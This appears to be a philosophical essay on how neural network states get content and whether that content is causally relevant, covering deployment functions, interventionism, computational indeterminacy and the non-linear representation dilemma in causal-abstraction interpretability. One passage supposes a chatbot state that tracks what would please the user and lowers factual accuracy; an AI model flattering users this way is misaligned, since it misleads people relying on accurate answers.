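The philosopher Iwan Williams takes this third approach in *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, the abstract of a talk he gave in July 2026 at the annual meeting of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology. Etiological functions are functions that come from a selection history. Williams argues that functions based on the intentions of designers, deployers and users are better suited to AI systems, because these systems are artefacts. He calls them deployment functions and defines them in two steps:

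- A system has the deployment function of doing X if agents design, deploy or use it to do X.
- A component has the deployment function of doing F if it contributes to the system's deployment function by doing F.

A chatbot that a company offers for answering factual questions has that function, even if its developers trained it only to predict the next token. It is harder to assign functions to its components this way. A clockmaker knows what each wheel in a clock is for, but nobody designed the individual components of a neural network, and often nobody knows that they exist. Hurshman argued in 2024 that such components can't get functions from anyone's intentions, because engineers don't have the necessary beliefs about them.

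Williams replies with the example of ancient Roman concrete. The Romans wanted concrete that would survive in seawater, and theirs did so unusually well. Researchers later found that certain minerals in it form plate-like structures that resist fractures. The Romans could not have known about these structures, but Williams holds that the minerals still had the function of forming them, because that is how they helped the concrete survive as the Romans wanted. In the same way, a state in a neural network can have a function that comes from the users' purpose, even if the users have never heard of that state.

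On this view, we can identify errors without looking at the past. Suppose people use a model to answer questions about geography, and one of its states contributes by carrying information about which country a question concerns. Someone asks for the capital of Italy, but the state takes the value it normally has for France, and the model answers "Paris". The state has failed to make its normal contribution to the users' purpose, so it has misrepresented the country, however it came to have that role. The untrained network that by chance had a trained model's weights would also have states with content as soon as people began to use it for something.

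Williams's account also improves on Cummins's definition of a component's function. On that definition, a faulty component just contributes to different capacities, so we have no reason to call it faulty. On Williams's account, a component malfunctions when it stops helping the system do what people want it to do.

Williams's main argument against selection history is that deployment functions are more useful to interpretability researchers, who usually want to know why a model succeeds or fails at its current tasks. Those tasks may differ from what its developers trained it to do. This is a good reason to describe components by their present contribution, but a weaker reason to think that the contribution determines what they represent. Egan could accept everything Williams says about these interests and treat it as evidence that content belongs to the gloss.

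Researchers also want to describe some states that don't contribute to anything people want. For example, a chatbot might have a state that tracks which answer would please the user, and this might make its answers to factual questions less accurate. It would be natural to say that the state represents what the user wants to hear. But if the chatbot's only function is to give accurate answers, the state doesn't contribute to that function, so the definition gives it no function of its own. A theory based on training could explain the state's content more easily, because people may have given higher ratings to answers that pleased them, and training would have reinforced those answers.

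### One network with two purposes

If purposes determine content, a change of purpose should be able to change the content. Søgaard imagines two providers who each adjust a copy of the same model, one to make it non-sexist and the other to make it socialist, and who by chance end up with identical weights. He asks whether the same output from the two models would now mean different things, and suggests that this would be hard to accept.

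The same question arises for internal states. The image classifier with a unit that becomes active for dogs and occasionally for foxes could have two users. A kennel connects one copy to a camera to find stray dogs, and a poultry farmer connects another copy, with the same weights, to a camera to detect any dog or fox that comes near the hens. When a fox walks past each camera, the unit becomes active in both networks and sets off an alarm.

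The kennel's alarm is false, while the farmer's is correct. Williams's abstract doesn't discuss a case like this, but his definitions seem to imply that the two units have different contents. The kennel's unit helps by indicating dogs, so it misrepresents the fox, whereas the farmer's unit helps by indicating dogs or foxes, so it represents the fox correctly. A unit that detects edges in the image would probably keep its content, because it does the same job for both users.

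On a theory based on training, by contrast, the unit has the same function in both copies because they share a single history. If training weakened the connections that made the unit respond to foxes, then even the farmer's alarm goes off because of a mistake inside the network, and the farmer is lucky that the mistake is useful. On the causal-role view, the unit's content could differ between the copies only if the alarm itself means something different to each owner.

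On this view, identical units in identical states could represent different things even when no experiment on the networks could tell them apart. This may seem strange, but we accept it for ordinary instruments. A clock that keeps Lisbon time is right in Lisbon and an hour slow in Madrid, although moving it changes nothing in its mechanism. The drinks machine in Panama is another example.

This view is harder to apply when purposes conflict. If the kennel and the farmer shared one camera and one network, the same activation would be both incorrect and correct when the fox appeared. Williams could accept this and say that a state has content only relative to a use. He could instead give priority to one person's purpose, but he mentions designers, deployers and users in his definition without ranking them. The problem often arises with commercial chatbots. A company may offer a model as a source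 of accurate information, and a novelist may use it to write convincing lies.

A defender of deployment functions could also deny that the unit's content changes. The Roman minerals contributed by forming plates, which is much more specific than "resisting seawater". If we describe the unit just as specifically, we might say that in both networks it contributes by indicating a certain shape of head and ears. It would then represent the same shape for both users and be correct about the fox both times. The kennel's false alarm would result from relying on a shape that some foxes share with dogs.

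Williams's definitions don't determine which of these descriptions is right, because a component can contribute to a purpose by doing several things at once. On the more specific description, users determine whether the unit has a function, but the mechanism largely determines what it represents. On the broader description, users determine what it represents as well. Moving the network from the kennel to the farm would then change whether the unit represents a fox correctly, without changing any weight or activation. The third premise of the argument for idle content requires this kind of change.

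## Whether content fixed outside the network can make a difference inside it

Suppose a small network forecasts tomorrow's temperature. If a is yesterday's temperature and b is today's, it computes

d = b − a

y = b + d

and prints y. A group in Lisbon and a group in Chicago run identical copies. One day both groups happen to enter 22 for yesterday and 21 for today. In both copies d is −1 and the network prints 20. The Lisbon group takes this to mean 20 degrees Celsius, a mild day. The Chicago group takes it to mean 20 degrees Fahrenheit, about −7 °C, and expects the pipes to freeze.

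Both forecasts could be right. Converting from Celsius to Fahrenheit means multiplying by 1.8 and adding 32, and

1.8(2b − a) + 32 = 2(1.8b + 32) − (1.8a + 32),

so it makes no difference whether we convert the temperatures before the network runs or convert its forecast afterwards. The weights suit either scale equally well, and only the users determine which one applies. In Lisbon, the state d = −1 represents a fall of one degree Celsius. In Chicago it represents a fall of one degree Fahrenheit, which is a little over half as much.

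The argument that content is causally idle requires a case like this, in which content differs while every weight and activation is the same. Whether the case shows that content is idle depends on the argument's test for causal relevance, especially on what "with other things held fixed" means in that test.

### What an intervention has to hold fixed

Woodward (2007), in *Interventionist Theories of Causation in Psychological Perspective*, divides recent accounts of causation into two main groups. Causal process theories require a physical process, such as a collision, that connects the cause to the effect. Difference-making theories require a cause to make a difference to its effect, compared with some suitable alternative. Woodward's own theory, interventionism, is a difference-making theory on which X is causally relevant to Y if some possible intervention on X would change Y. An intervention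 is an idealised experiment that sets the value of X and overrides whatever normally determines it. It must not affect Y by any route that bypasses X, and it must not be correlated with other causes of Y.

A flagpole and its shadow illustrate the test. We can calculate the pole's height from the shadow's length and the sun's position, but moving the light source changes the shadow without changing the pole, so the shadow doesn't explain the height. The philosopher Michael Rescorla uses this example in an interview, 3:16 AM's *Bayesian Models*, and contrasts it with gas in a container. Heating the gas raises its pressure, so temperature is causally relevant to pressure, and we can know this without tracing any molecules. Geiger, Harding and Icard take the same broad approach to neural networks, where an interchange intervention corresponds to heating the gas.

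The gas example also shows that we must be careful about which other things we hold fixed. The temperature of a gas depends on how fast its molecules move, so it can't rise while every molecule keeps its speed. If we had to hold those speeds fixed, temperature would be irrelevant to pressure. Interventionists therefore don't hold fixed the facts that a property consists in. This leaves open whether we should hold the vehicle fixed when we ask about content. If the content can't change without the vehicle changing, we should let both change, but if the two can vary separately, as they do when people switch from Celsius to Fahrenheit, there is a good case for holding the vehicle fixed.

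Jaegwon Kim's exclusion argument challenges this approach. Kim argues that if a physical state is enough to cause some behaviour, a mental property that isn't identical to any physical property contributes nothing to causing it. Interventionists can reply that the motion of a gas's molecules is enough to cause its pressure, yet we don't conclude that its temperature is irrelevant. But this reply works only if causal relevance means making a difference. Someone who thinks a cause must produce its effect by a physical process could insist that only the molecules' motion is a cause.

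### Rescorla's defence of content

Rescorla (2012), in *The Causal Relevance of Content to Computation*, uses the interventionist test to answer the worry that, if the mind is a computer, the contents of our thoughts have no effects. The worry starts from Fodor's formality condition, the claim that computation responds only to syntax. Many philosophers have accepted this condition and then tried to find some other role for content. Rescorla thinks they have little chance of finding one, because the condition is already very close to the claim that content does nothing. He denies that the condition is true of computation in general.

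His example is someone who wants a drink of water and walks to the sink. An intervention that made her want orange juice instead would have to replace her mental representation of water with one of orange juice, and she would then behave differently. So the content of her desire is causally relevant to her behaviour.

Rescorla does not extend this conclusion to ordinary computers. He said in an interview with 3:16 AM that we can change what a computer's states mean by reinterpreting them, without changing the computation. He concludes that a system with only derived content responds only to syntax, while one that helps to generate its own content, as he thinks humans do, can also respond to meaning. On this view, whether we read the forecasting network's numbers as Celsius or Fahrenheit makes no difference to what it prints.

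Some of what d represents may still be relevant. The users choose the scale, but on the causal-role view the wiring determines that d represents the change from one day to the next on that scale. So only part of d's content can vary freely while the computation stays the same. Rescorla counts digital computers as a paradigm of derived content, though he leaves open whether a very sophisticated robot might be different. A trained network may be just as hard to classify if its training gives its states content of their own.

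The two cases Rescorla compares are also mismatched, because changing a desire for water into a desire for orange juice changes the vehicle, while reinterpreting the "20" does not. If we treat the network like the thirsty person and set d to 3 instead of −1, the state represents a rise of three degrees and the forecast goes up to 24. In the human case, Rescorla counts content as relevant if manipulating it at least sometimes changes behaviour. By that standard, the content of d seems relevant too, even though it is inherited.

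Human thoughts can also seem to fail the stricter test that Rescorla applies to computers. In Hilary Putnam's original Twin Earth example, the planet has a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical composition. Someone there whose brain works exactly like the thirsty person's wants that liquid, not water, yet walks to the sink in the same way. Rescorla discusses such cases and doesn't think they make content irrelevant. If he is right to discount them because other changes of content do affect behaviour, it is hard to see why one reinterpretation that leaves behaviour unchanged should make all of a network's content irrelevant.

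It is better to ask whether content makes a difference relative to a particular alternative, as Woodward's description of difference-making already suggests. The forecast depended on whether d represented a fall of one degree or a rise of three, but not on whether the fall was in Celsius or Fahrenheit. The content of a single state can therefore make a difference relative to one alternative but not another.

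### Whether a cause can depend on its surroundings

Carrie Figdor (2008), in *Semantic Externalism and the Mechanics of Thought*, examines an argument that would rule out many contents as causes before anyone did an experiment. It uses the notion of supervenience: one set of properties supervenes on another if there can be no difference in the first without a difference in the second. The argument runs:

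1. The contents of ordinary psychological states do not supervene on intrinsic physical properties, meaning those a thing could have whatever its surroundings were like.
2. Only intrinsic physical properties, or properties that supervene on them, can be causally efficacious.
3. Therefore, the contents of ordinary psychological states are not causally efficacious.

The scale of the forecasting network is an obvious candidate for this treatment, since the two copies have no intrinsic differences at all.

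Figdor argues that the case against content assumes, without support, that every structural property of the brain is intrinsic. Neuroscientists might classify some neural structures partly by the environment those structures work in. If content supervened on such structures, it could depend on the thinker's surroundings and still be a candidate cause. She claims only that a computational theory of mind allows content to be a cause, and that scientists have to find out whether it is.

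This is harder to apply to an artificial network. Engineers can specify all the weights and activations of the forecasting network without mentioning the weather or its users, so they have no comparable reason to think its structure depends on its surroundings. But Figdor's second point applies to artificial networks too. Syntax isn't a simple physical property either. Being a noun, for example, depends on what a symbol does in a system of rules. Fodor explained how syntax could have effects by comparing symbols to keys, whose shapes determine which locks they open. A syntactic property has effects because some physical property realises it. Figdor argues that if we accept this explanation for syntax, we can't consistently reject it for meanings that supervene on physical structure in the same way.

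### Program explanation

In papers from 1988 and 1990, Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit developed an account of how one property can matter through another. In one of their examples, water boils in a sealed glass flask and the flask cracks. A particular molecule struck the glass, and its momentum broke a bond. If that molecule had missed, another would almost certainly have cracked the flask a moment later, because boiling water contains so many fast molecules. The temperature ensured that some molecule would break a bond, though it didn't break the bond itself.

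Jackson and Pettit say that the temperature "programs for" the cracking. They distinguish a causally efficacious property, which produces the effect, from a causally relevant one, which may only ensure that an efficacious property is present. An explanation that mentions the temperature is a program explanation. It doesn't identify the molecule that cracked the flask, but it shows that the flask would have cracked even without that molecule, which a description of one collision would not.

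Suppose engineers train ten networks to make the same forecast from different random starting weights. One might store the change in temperature in a single unit, and another might spread it over several units, like the rotated network that computed "and". In a third, the state might be positive when the temperature falls, and a later layer might subtract it. In all ten, a state that represents a fall lowers the forecast. If we know only that a network represents a fall of one degree, we can predict that it has some vehicle that will lower the forecast by one, without knowing which. Content would then program for the output roughly as temperature programs for the crack.

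Content fixed outside the network can make a difference inside it only under certain conditions. A damaged network might register a fall in temperature in a state that no longer affects the output. Similarly, boiling water cracks a flask only if the glass is weak enough. For the network, the conditions include that users enter temperatures on a consistent scale and that training left the right connections in place.

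The explanation needs only the fact that the state represents a fall of one degree on whatever scale the users have chosen. Stephen Yablo's 1992 principle of proportionality supports leaving out which scale that is. He imagines a pigeon that has learned to peck at red things and is shown a scarlet triangle. It pecks because the triangle is red, since it would have pecked at any other shade of red too. Citing the scarlet shade would make that explanation too specific, just as citing Celsius would here.

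Program explanation gives content a weaker role than many people want it to have. Figdor lists Jackson and Pettit among the philosophers who give content second-class status, since on their account the physical realisers still produce all the effects. But temperature has the same status in the flask example. If we are willing to say that the flask cracked because the water was boiling, we should be willing to say that the forecast fell because the network represented a fall in temperature.

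### When users correct the network

So far, the weights of the two copies have stayed the same. Now suppose each copy also gives a probability of frost,

q = σ(t − y),

where y is the forecast, t is an adjustable threshold and σ again gives a number between 0 and 1. Both copies start with t = 10. For a forecast of 20, they give a probability of about 0.00005.

After each forecast, the users report whether there was frost. Let c be 1 if there was and 0 if there wasn't. With a learning rate of 1, gradient descent changes the threshold by

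Δt = c − q.

Suppose both copies forecast 20 on eleven days, and every forecast is correct on its users' scale. Lisbon has no frost on any of those days, so each report lowers t by about 0.00005 and t stays very close to 10. Chicago has frost on all of them. The first report raises t to almost 11, and after the eleventh t is about 20.2. Chicago's copy now gives a frost probability of 0.55 for a forecast of 20, while Lisbon's still gives 0.00005. If the Chicago group had used Celsius, a forecast of 20 would have meant a mild day, and they would have reported no frost.

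| What changes | What stays the same | What the network does | How content is active |
|---|---|---|---|
| The vehicle: an experimenter sets d to 3 instead of −1 | The scale, the inputs and the weights | Its forecast rises from 20 to 24 | Representing a rise rather than a fall makes a difference, through the vehicle |
| The convention: the Lisbon group starts reading "20" as Fahrenheit | The inputs, weights and activations | It prints 20 as before | The scale makes no difference to this output, though people may put on coats |
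| The weights: users' reports retrain both copies | The starting weights and the numbers entered | Its probability of frost for a forecast of 20 rises to 0.55 in Chicago but not in Lisbon | The scale makes a difference to later outputs, through the users |

Retraining makes the users' temperature scale what Dretske would call a structuring cause, because the scale helps to explain why a forecast of 20 now leads to a frost warning in Chicago. If the scale changed but the new weights stayed fixed, the next output would be the same. So the scale can make no difference within a single run even though it helped shape the weights over months of training.

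The scale that users read can affect the weights only through the reports. If a clerk sent Chicago's reports to Lisbon's copy by mistake, that copy's threshold would rise to 20.2 even though its users read Celsius. One might object that the reports therefore changed the network, not the meaning of "20". But the scale can still be a cause, since an electrician also affects a furnace only through the wires.

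A harder problem is that the users' habits both make "20" mean 20 degrees Fahrenheit and lead the users to report frost. Perhaps the habits cause the reports and the meaning is a by-product. We can't settle this by changing the meaning and keeping the habits, because the meaning consists at least partly in those habits.

### The entanglement objection

Gómez Sánchez (2024), in *Does matter mind content?*, argues that this kind of problem affects a family of defences of content, including Rescorla's and an earlier one by Barry Loewer and Ernest Lepore. According to these defences, a property is relevant if certain counterfactuals (statements about what would happen if things were different) are true of it, and content meets this condition. Gómez Sánchez objects that irrelevant properties also meet even the most sophisticated conditions of this kind if they are "entangled" with relevant ones,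 so that the two vary together.

The forecasting network illustrates the problem. We can call its state a "3 March state" if d is −1, a "4 March state" if d is 0, and so on, with one day for each degree. Because these labels are defined in terms of d, no change of habit or convention can separate the date from the number. To turn a 3 March state into a 7 March state, we have to change d from −1 to 3, and the forecast then rises from 20 to 24. By the interventionist test, the date would be causally relevant to the forecast, which it obviously isn't.

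We can't hold d fixed while changing the date, but interventionists have already agreed not to hold fixed the facts that a property consists in. Otherwise, the temperature of a gas would count as irrelevant to its pressure. By the same rule, the date counts as relevant too. Rescorla's example of a thirsty person raises the same question. If she can't switch from wanting water to wanting orange juice without a change in her mental representation, we can't tell from the experiment whether the content made a difference or merely accompanied something that did.

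Proportionality doesn't exclude the date, because each date corresponds to exactly one value of d and so is neither more nor less specific than the number. Another possible reply is that only natural properties can be causally relevant, and that "being a 3 March state" is artificial. This excludes the date, but it may exclude too much. A state's being about Paris could depend on centuries of French and English usage, or on billions of training passages, and it isn't clear that such a complicated property is natural enough. Gómez Sánchez holds that neither proportionality nor naturalness offers an easy solution.

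The objection means that passing the interventionist test isn't enough to show that content is relevant. It doesn't prove that content is irrelevant. We could define dates for the temperatures of a gas and produce the same puzzle about its pressure, so any theory of causal relevance based on counterfactuals has to deal with this puzzle.

Gómez Sánchez suggests that defenders of content should look instead at the lawful psychological generalisations that explain why the counterfactuals are true. For people, these might include the rule that someone who wants water and believes there is some at the sink will tend to go there. Rescorla's work on perception offers a more precise candidate. Some scientists explain several visual illusions by supposing that the perceptual system assigns a high prior probability to objects moving slowly. Rescorla told 3:16 AM that when researchers manipulate this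 prior, objects appear to move faster. The generalisation concerns what the perceptual system takes to be likely, and it holds without any detailed account of the neurons involved.

A similar approach works quite well for the ten forecasting networks. "A state that represents a fall lowers the forecast" is true of all ten. "A 5 March state raises the forecast" is true of the original network, where d = 1 stands for a rise, but false of a network that stores a fall of one degree as 1 and subtracts it. We could write a new list of dates for each network so that the same date always stood for the same change in temperature, but then the dates would be another way of specifying the content. This gives some reason to treat content differently from an arbitrary property that varies with the same numbers.

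How much this matters depends on whether such generalisations exist for larger networks and hold beyond the cases researchers used to find them. Such generalisations also wouldn't restore any role for the scale within a single run, because every generalisation about the ten networks is equally true in Celsius and Fahrenheit.

### One gate that computes two functions

Harbecke and Shagrir (2026), in *From Computational Indeterminacy to the Causal Relevance of Mental Content*, argue that content is causally relevant even if computation is insensitive to it, because a single physical state can realise more than one formal system. This is called computational indeterminacy, and the usual example is a simple electronic gate.

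Shagrir, in *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, describes a gate called S with two inputs and one output. Call a voltage between 5 and 10 volts high and a voltage below 5 volts low. The output is low if both inputs are low, and high otherwise. Which logical function this is depends on whether we let a high or a low voltage stand for "true":

| Input 1 | Input 2 | Output | With high as "true" | With low as "true" |
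|---|---|---|---|---|
| high | high | high | true, true → true | false, false → false |
| high | low | high | true, false → true | false, true → false |
| low | high | high | false, true → true | true, false → false |
| low | low | low | false, false → false | true, true → true |

If high voltage counts as "true", S is an OR gate, whose output is true if at least one input is. If low voltage counts as "true" instead, the same voltages make S an AND gate, whose output is true only if both inputs are.

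The same thing happens in the circuit for Premack's task. If we swap 1 and 0 throughout, every "same" gate becomes a "different" gate, which outputs 1 when its inputs differ. The two descriptions are of the same events and are equally accurate.

Shagrir then connects S to an arm with touch sensors on its left and right. In one arrangement, a sensor sends a high voltage when pressed, and the arm moves if at least one sensor is pressed. In another, a sensor sends a low voltage when pressed, and the arm moves only if both are pressed. We would naturally explain the arm's movement by saying that S computes OR in the first arrangement and AND in the second. But S is the same gate in both, so facts outside it must determine which explanation is right. Shagrir proposes that the right explanation depends on what the voltages represent. A high voltage represents pressure on the arm in the first arrangement,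 and a low voltage does in the second.

This suggests how content could be relevant to a computation that is insensitive to it. S responds to its voltages regardless of what they represent. But if their content determines that S computes OR, and the arm moves when one side is touched because S computes OR, then the content helps to explain the movement. Harbecke and Shagrir remain neutral on exactly how causation at this higher level relates to physical causation, so they needn't claim that the content alters any voltage.

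Shagrir has long defended a connection between content and computation. His *Content, Computation and Externalism* discusses Tyler Burge's claim that a change in content may alter which computation a cognitive system performs. For the causal question, the gate is useful mainly as a definite test case for such a claim.

### Egan's reply to Shagrir

In *Author's Reply to Oron Shagrir* on The Brains Blog, Egan answers that causal facts, not semantic ones, determine how the arm moves. How S responds to any pair of voltages depends on its internal organisation, and which voltages it receives depends on its sensors. Together, these facts explain the movement. They may support describing a high voltage as representing pressure, but for Egan that description is a gloss.

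She seems to be right about the movement. Suppose we keep the sensors, the gate and the arm as they are in the OR arrangement, but everyone agrees that a high voltage now represents the absence of pressure. The arm still moves when something touches only one side. To make it move only when both sides are touched, somebody has to change the wiring.

But Shagrir also argues against Egan's own theory, and her reply is weaker here. Egan includes mathematical content in the theory proper, so she needs a reason to say that S computes OR in one arrangement and AND in the other. If she says that the table of voltages completely describes the computation, then the description includes neither OR nor AND, and mathematical content seems to belong to the gloss too. She replies that nothing remains indeterminate once we specify how S behaves under different voltages. That is true of the voltages, but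 both columns of truth values fit them equally well.

One of several other ways to decide what a gate computes is to use its physical properties alone, a proposal by Joe Dewhurst that Fresco (2021) discusses in *Long-arm functional individuation of computation*. This avoids the problem but has serious drawbacks. A hydraulic gate couldn't compute the same function as an electronic one, even if it responded to water pressure in the same pattern as the electronic gate responds to voltage. Even two AND gates in one phone would perform different computations, because their voltages are never exactly alike.

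Coelho Mollo groups physical states by how the whole device responds to them, so a hydraulic gate and an electronic gate can perform the same computation. He treats the choice between calling a gate AND or OR as a step beyond identifying its computation. Fresco objects that this separates computations from the scientific explanations that use them. For example, researchers explain how a locust times its escape from an approaching object partly by saying that one of its neurons multiplies. Coelho Mollo could still call this a good mathematical explanation, but he couldn't say that multiplication identifies the neuron's computation.

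Fresco prefers to take the system's interaction with its environment into account, and he lets things in the world count as inputs and outputs. For the arm, this could mean looking at how it responds when objects press on its two sides. He defends this "long-arm" approach against the charge that it amounts to the semantic view. If he is right, facts outside a gate can determine what it computes, and content is not needed. That would undercut the step in Shagrir's argument from external facts to content.

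Whether Egan's contrast between causal and semantic facts holds also depends on what gives a state its content. If a voltage represents pressure because pressure causes it and because it makes the arm respond to pressure, then the causal facts Egan cites are the facts that give the voltage its content. She would still deny that calling them semantic adds anything to the explanation, but she couldn't say that they are separate from the semantic facts. If the voltage represents pressure only because people have agreed that it does, her reply is much stronger, since the agreement could change without affecting the arm.

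Suppose we connect each of the original copies of the forecasting network to a boiler. The controller in Lisbon starts the boiler when the forecast is below 18, and the one in Chicago starts it when the forecast is below 64. Both networks print 20, but only Chicago's boiler comes on. Someone who thinks content depends on how the rest of a system uses a state could say that the controllers help make one "20" Celsius and the other Fahrenheit. On this view, an engineer who changed Chicago's setting from 64 to 18 would change both what the "20" represents there and whether the boiler starts. If the scale instead depends only on what people say, they could switch to Celsius without touching the controller, and the boiler would come on as before.

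## Whether causal structure settles which content a state has

If a state gets its content from the way the rest of a system uses it, the facts about use have to favour one content over others. On the causal-role view, two units in the network for Premack's task represent whether the faces match because they behave like the variable for matching faces in a simple circuit. We learn little from this if the same network also matches every other algorithm for the task. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that, under certain assumptions, a network does match all of them unless we limit how we translate between the network and the algorithm.

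### A theorem about unrestricted translation

To test whether a network implements an algorithm, researchers first recode the activations in each layer and then treat the new coordinates as the algorithm's variables. In distributed alignment search, the recoding is a rotation. Sutter and colleagues allow any recoding that we can reverse. They show that every algorithm for a task is then a causal abstraction of every network that meets five assumptions:

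- We could number the network's possible inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on. This is true of texts and digital images.
- No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
- For each layer and each possible output, some activation vector makes the rest of the network give that output.
- The network is large enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own unit, in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
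- The network solves the task for every input.

The hand-built network for Premack's task violates the second assumption. Its first hidden layer is all zeros both for two diamonds with two smiles and for two circles with two frowns, so no recoding of that layer could recover which shape came first. Such collisions seem to be unusual in larger networks. Sutter and colleagues prove that, ignoring rounding error, a transformer with random starting weights has none, with probability 1.

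A layer with two units is enough to show the idea of the proof. We number the inputs and recode the activations for input n as the pair (n, n), so either coordinate identifies the input. We let the first coordinate stand for a variable in the algorithm, such as B₂, because n determines B₂'s value.

Suppose we run the network on input 3 and replace the first coordinate with the one from input 7. The result is (7, 3). No input has this code, so we can choose which activation vector it decodes to. The algorithm determines what the answer should be when B₂ has its value from input 7 and everything else comes from input 3. We find a vector that makes the rest of the network give this answer, and stipulate that (7, 3) decodes to it.

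The third assumption guarantees that at least one such vector exists. Vectors very close to it give the same answer, so there are more such vectors than whole numbers. Since we can number the pairs, there are enough vectors for all of them. If we don't swap anything, the coding and decoding cancel out and the network gives its usual answer, which is correct by the fifth assumption. The full proof repeats this construction layer by layer.

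In this construction, the recoding carries out the algorithm, because we looked up the right answer for (7, 3) and chose activations that would produce it. In the hand-built network, the weights themselves combined matching shapes from one run with mismatched faces from another. Both cases meet the definition of causal abstraction.

### What flexible recodings did in practice

The theorem shows only that a suitable recoding exists. Sutter and colleagues also tried to learn such recodings from examples, using reversible neural networks. They began with Premack's task and a three-layer network that solved it almost perfectly. The swaps became substantially less accurate in the third layer with linear recodings, as used in the earlier study, but were close to perfect in all three layers with non-linear recodings. Whether the two comparisons seemed to disappear in the third layer therefore depended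 on the kind of recoding the researchers used.

The most flexible recodings also reached an accuracy of over 80% on a network with random weights, which had learned nothing.

The researchers then tested Pythia language models with between 31 million and 410 million parameters. In the task, a short text introduces two people, such as Juana and Kristi, and stops just before naming the person Kristi gave something to. The model should continue with "Juana". The proposed algorithm's one intermediate variable records whether the giver was named first or second. Only the larger models learned the task, but with non-linear recodings, untrained models of every size agreed perfectly with the algorithm. The recodings also aligned the algorithm, though less accurately, with small models that failed the task even after full training.

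A network can score well as an implementation of an algorithm even if it can't do the task the algorithm solves. The score measures the network's answers after a swap, and the recoding determines which activations the network receives at that point, so a powerful recoding can supply an ability that the network lacks.

For Premack's task, the algorithm that stores the identity of the first object still did not fit, and accuracy was near 50% for every kind of recoding. The network had apparently not lost the information, since the researchers checked 1.28 million inputs and found no two with the same activations. A recoding trained on only 1,000 examples reached over 99% accuracy on those examples, but one trained on the full training set did not exceed 55% even on the examples it was trained on. The recoding that the theorem describes was probably too complicated to learn.

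Geiger, Harding and Icard mention this difficulty when they describe how contrived the theorem's translations are. The difficulty is only partly reassuring, because the flexible recodings handled the other algorithms without it.

### Rocks, walls and a circuit with a stray part

Philosophers have made similar arguments about ordinary objects. Searle claimed that the wall behind him was running WordStar, and Hilary Putnam argued in 1988 that a rock implements every simple program of a certain kind. Suppose a program passes through state A, then B, then A again. The rock's atoms are always moving, so it is in a different physical state at each moment. If we call its first and third states "A" and its second "B", the rock has passed through A, B and A.

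This translation covers only what the rock happened to do, not what would have happened if the program had started in state B. It also treats the whole rock as a single state, whereas most programs have several variables that affect one another. Chalmers replied in the 1990s that a system implements a program only if separate parts of the system correspond to separate parts of the program's state, with the same causal relations among them. Many philosophers assumed that causal requirements of this kind would solve the problem.

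Geiger, Harding and Icard argue that the new theorem is a stronger version of the old argument. The theorem's translations give each variable its own coordinate and get the right result for every input and every swap, so they meet the causal requirements that the rock fails.

They also describe a circuit that shows how strange such a translation can be, even on a small scale:

D₁ = same(A₁, A₂)

D₂ = same(same(A₁, A₂), same(A₃, A₄))

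C = D₂.

D₂ computes the whole answer directly from the four inputs, and C copies it. D₁ records whether the shapes match, but we could remove it, like the calculator's stray wire, without changing any of the answers. No part of the circuit records whether the faces match.

But we can recode this circuit by letting B₁ be D₁ and B₂ be same(D₁, D₂). For instance, if the shapes match and the answer is "no", then D₁ is 1 and D₂ is 0, so B₂ is 0, which is correct because the faces must differ. The recoded circuit is the original circuit for Premack's task, with both of its comparisons.

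To make the new circuit act as if the shapes didn't match, however, we have to set D₁ to 0 and also replace D₂, the part of the circuit that produces the answer, with a component that outputs 1 when the faces differ.

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that this circuit implements the original algorithm in a minimal sense, because an experimenter can use the translation to control it. They don't think it follows that the algorithm explains the circuit's success well, or that we should explain this success by saying that the circuit represents whether the faces match. This seems right, but it means that implementing an algorithm isn't enough to give a state its content, and that we also need a reason to prefer one translation.

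### Which translations to allow

Allowing only linear recodings, such as rotations, would block the theorem, and this restriction has some independent support. Transformers do much of their processing by multiplying activations by weights, so later layers can easily pick up information that lies along a direction. In the largest Pythia model that Sutter and colleagues tested, the accuracy of linear recodings rose roughly in step with the model's own performance, which began to improve after about 3,000 training steps. A non-linear recoding with eight layers was nearly perfect from the start, when the model could not yet do the task. The researchers say this inclines them towards the linear view, but that they can't justify the intuition formally. Even the linear recodings sometimes scored higher than the model, so they may have supplied some of the ability too.

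It isn't clear that networks always store information linearly. Csordás and colleagues trained small networks to repeat sequences of symbols and found that the networks stored each symbol's identity in the direction of a vector and its position in the vector's size. If two positions hold the same symbol, their vectors lie along the same line, and no rotation will separate them. Geiger, Harding and Icard know of no comparable case in a pretrained large language model. But even if language models do store information linearly, that is a fact about how training tends to turn out. If researchers found a language model that stored countries non-linearly and used this information to answer questions, it would be odd to deny that the model represented countries.

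Without a limit of this kind, researchers have to trade accuracy against complexity and have no agreed way to do so. Sutter and colleagues call this the non-linear representation dilemma. Researchers who train probes had the same problem, because a complex enough probe can memorise the answers. They tried penalising long descriptions and testing how much a probe could memorise, but never settled on a solution.

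Another proposal, which Shagrir and Rescorla have defended in different forms, is to first settle what the states represent and then allow only translations that respect this. That would rule out the recoding that gave input n the pair (n, n), unless the pair's first coordinate already represented whether the faces match. Someone who thinks that content comes from training or from users could accept this restriction, but a causal-role theorist can't, because on that view the intermediate states have no content until we choose a translation. The restriction also reverses the order of explanation, since content would help to settle which algorithm a network implements.

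Geiger, Harding and Icard would rather ask whether a translation generalises. If we only wanted to explain how one network responds to a fixed list of inputs, they say, it is hard to see what we could demand beyond a translation that lets us control it perfectly. But researchers almost always see only a small sample of a model's behaviour and want to predict the rest, including what the model will do after further training. The boundaries of the task are often vague too.

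A translation is more likely to help with new cases if its vehicles are, in their word, "native" to the way the system works. When a child moves from faces to arrows, for instance, she has to put "same direction" into the state that previously held "same expression". If we pick a state that plays no such part in her thinking, we can't use it to predict whether she will succeed.

The theorem's recoding covers every possible input, but writing it down requires working out the algorithm's answer for every combination of inputs in advance. The useful test of generalisation is whether a recoding learned from some cases works for others. The non-linear recodings for Pythia did well on new sentences of the same kind, but their accuracy was low when none of the names in the test sentences had appeared in the training sentences. This is a reason to reject them that doesn't depend on assuming linearity.

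There is also some evidence that better translations pass such tests. Geiger, Harding and Icard report that Huang and colleagues found in 2025 that variables located with linear recodings help to predict how a model will behave when a task changes. In one task, a model has to say whether a price lies between two numbers. A researcher can change the task by giving the price in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira, which does not affect the comparison but might confuse the model. Roughly, the models succeeded when they had fitted the new input to the algorithm they already used. Examining the causal variables helped to predict whether they would succeed in cases where other methods could fail.

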